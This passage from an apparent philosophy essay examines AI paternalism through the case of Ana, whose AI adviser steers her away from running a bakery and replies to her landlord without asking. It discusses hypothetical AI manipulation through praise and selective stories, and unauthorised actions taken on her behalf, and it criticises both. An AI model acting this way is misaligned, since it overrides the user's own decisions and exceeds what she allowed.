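But people change what they want as they learn, and an AI that never influenced anyone's wishes could hardly discuss a career. It matters how the change came about. If the AI had shown Ana a fair sample of stories about running a bakery and she had lost interest, she would have changed her own mind. Praise and selective stories influence her whether or not they give her a reason to change it. Her later approval isn't a reliable test either, since the AI may have shaped that too. Better tests are whether she could see what the AI was doing and respond to it, and whether it would have helped her just as readily if she had still wanted the bakery.

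Another part of the test by Sturgeon and colleagues covered a simpler version of this problem. Simulated users had to choose between a strange priority of their own, such as a strong liking for palindromes, and something conventional, such as money. Models scored well if they helped with the user's own priority, but they averaged only 42.1 percent. Anthropic's models, which did best at leaving important decisions to users, did worst here, at 25.1 percent. So a model can refuse to decide for people and still push them towards what most people want.

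Other people still have to respect Ana's decision to take the job, just as they had to when her home town had shaped her preferences. But the AI's developer can't use her decision as a defence, any more than the owner of the brick kiln could use Jayamma's.

### Whether software can insult anyone

One might object that an AI can't insult Ana as the adviser did, because an insult requires an attitude and software has no contempt for her. This is a serious difficulty for Quong, who traces the wrong to the paternalist's negative judgment. The earlier experiments also suggested that people mind less when a coin or an AI decides for them than when a person does.

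However, symbolic value doesn't depend entirely on what the AI thinks. If a bank's AI asks most customers before moving their money but doesn't ask those over 75, it treats older customers as less competent, whatever it thinks, if it thinks at all. This objection mostly disappears if the AI asks nobody.

The answer is different on the authority view, because an act can wrong Ana without insulting her. Parry's neighbour trespasses when he washes her dishes, even if he admires her. But only someone who can owe her a duty can trespass. Ana also lost the bakery to the burst pipe, and she has no claim against a pipe. Whether an AI is more like the neighbour or the pipe depends on whether it can understand and respond to her claim on it, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. Ana can direct her claim at the AI's developer without settling that question.

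### Whether the wrong is the developer's

Suppose the developer built the AI to act secretly whenever this would make users better off. The developer then wrongs Ana, much as the adviser would have by hiring someone to ring the landlord. This is so even though nobody at the company has heard of her, because they decided that they were entitled to settle her career, and everyone else's, whenever their system would choose better.

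De Marneffe might say this is no more insulting than a speed limit. But a speed limit protects other road users, and citizens can read it, argue about it and vote for a government that will change it. Ana can't do any of this about a rule she doesn't know exists. If the developer announces the rule and she agrees to it, her case becomes one of delegation.

The blame is harder to place if nobody intended the AI to act this way. A developer might train it to please users and find that it has started replying to their landlords without asking. The developer never meant to decide anything for Ana, so it wasn't paternalistic, but it may have been negligent if it could have discovered the behaviour by testing, or knew about it and did nothing. Ana could then complain that the developer was careless with decisions that belonged to her. Other companies may share the responsibility. If an insurer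 supplied the agent and told it to favour insurance jobs, Ana should complain to the insurer first, and she may also ask why the developer allowed it.

If nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the AI would do, and the AI can't owe Ana anything, then perhaps nobody wronged her at the time, but she still lost a decision that was hers to make. Once the developer finds out, it owes her an explanation and whatever help it can give in getting the lease back. It would wrong her if it kept quiet because it thought she was happier not knowing.
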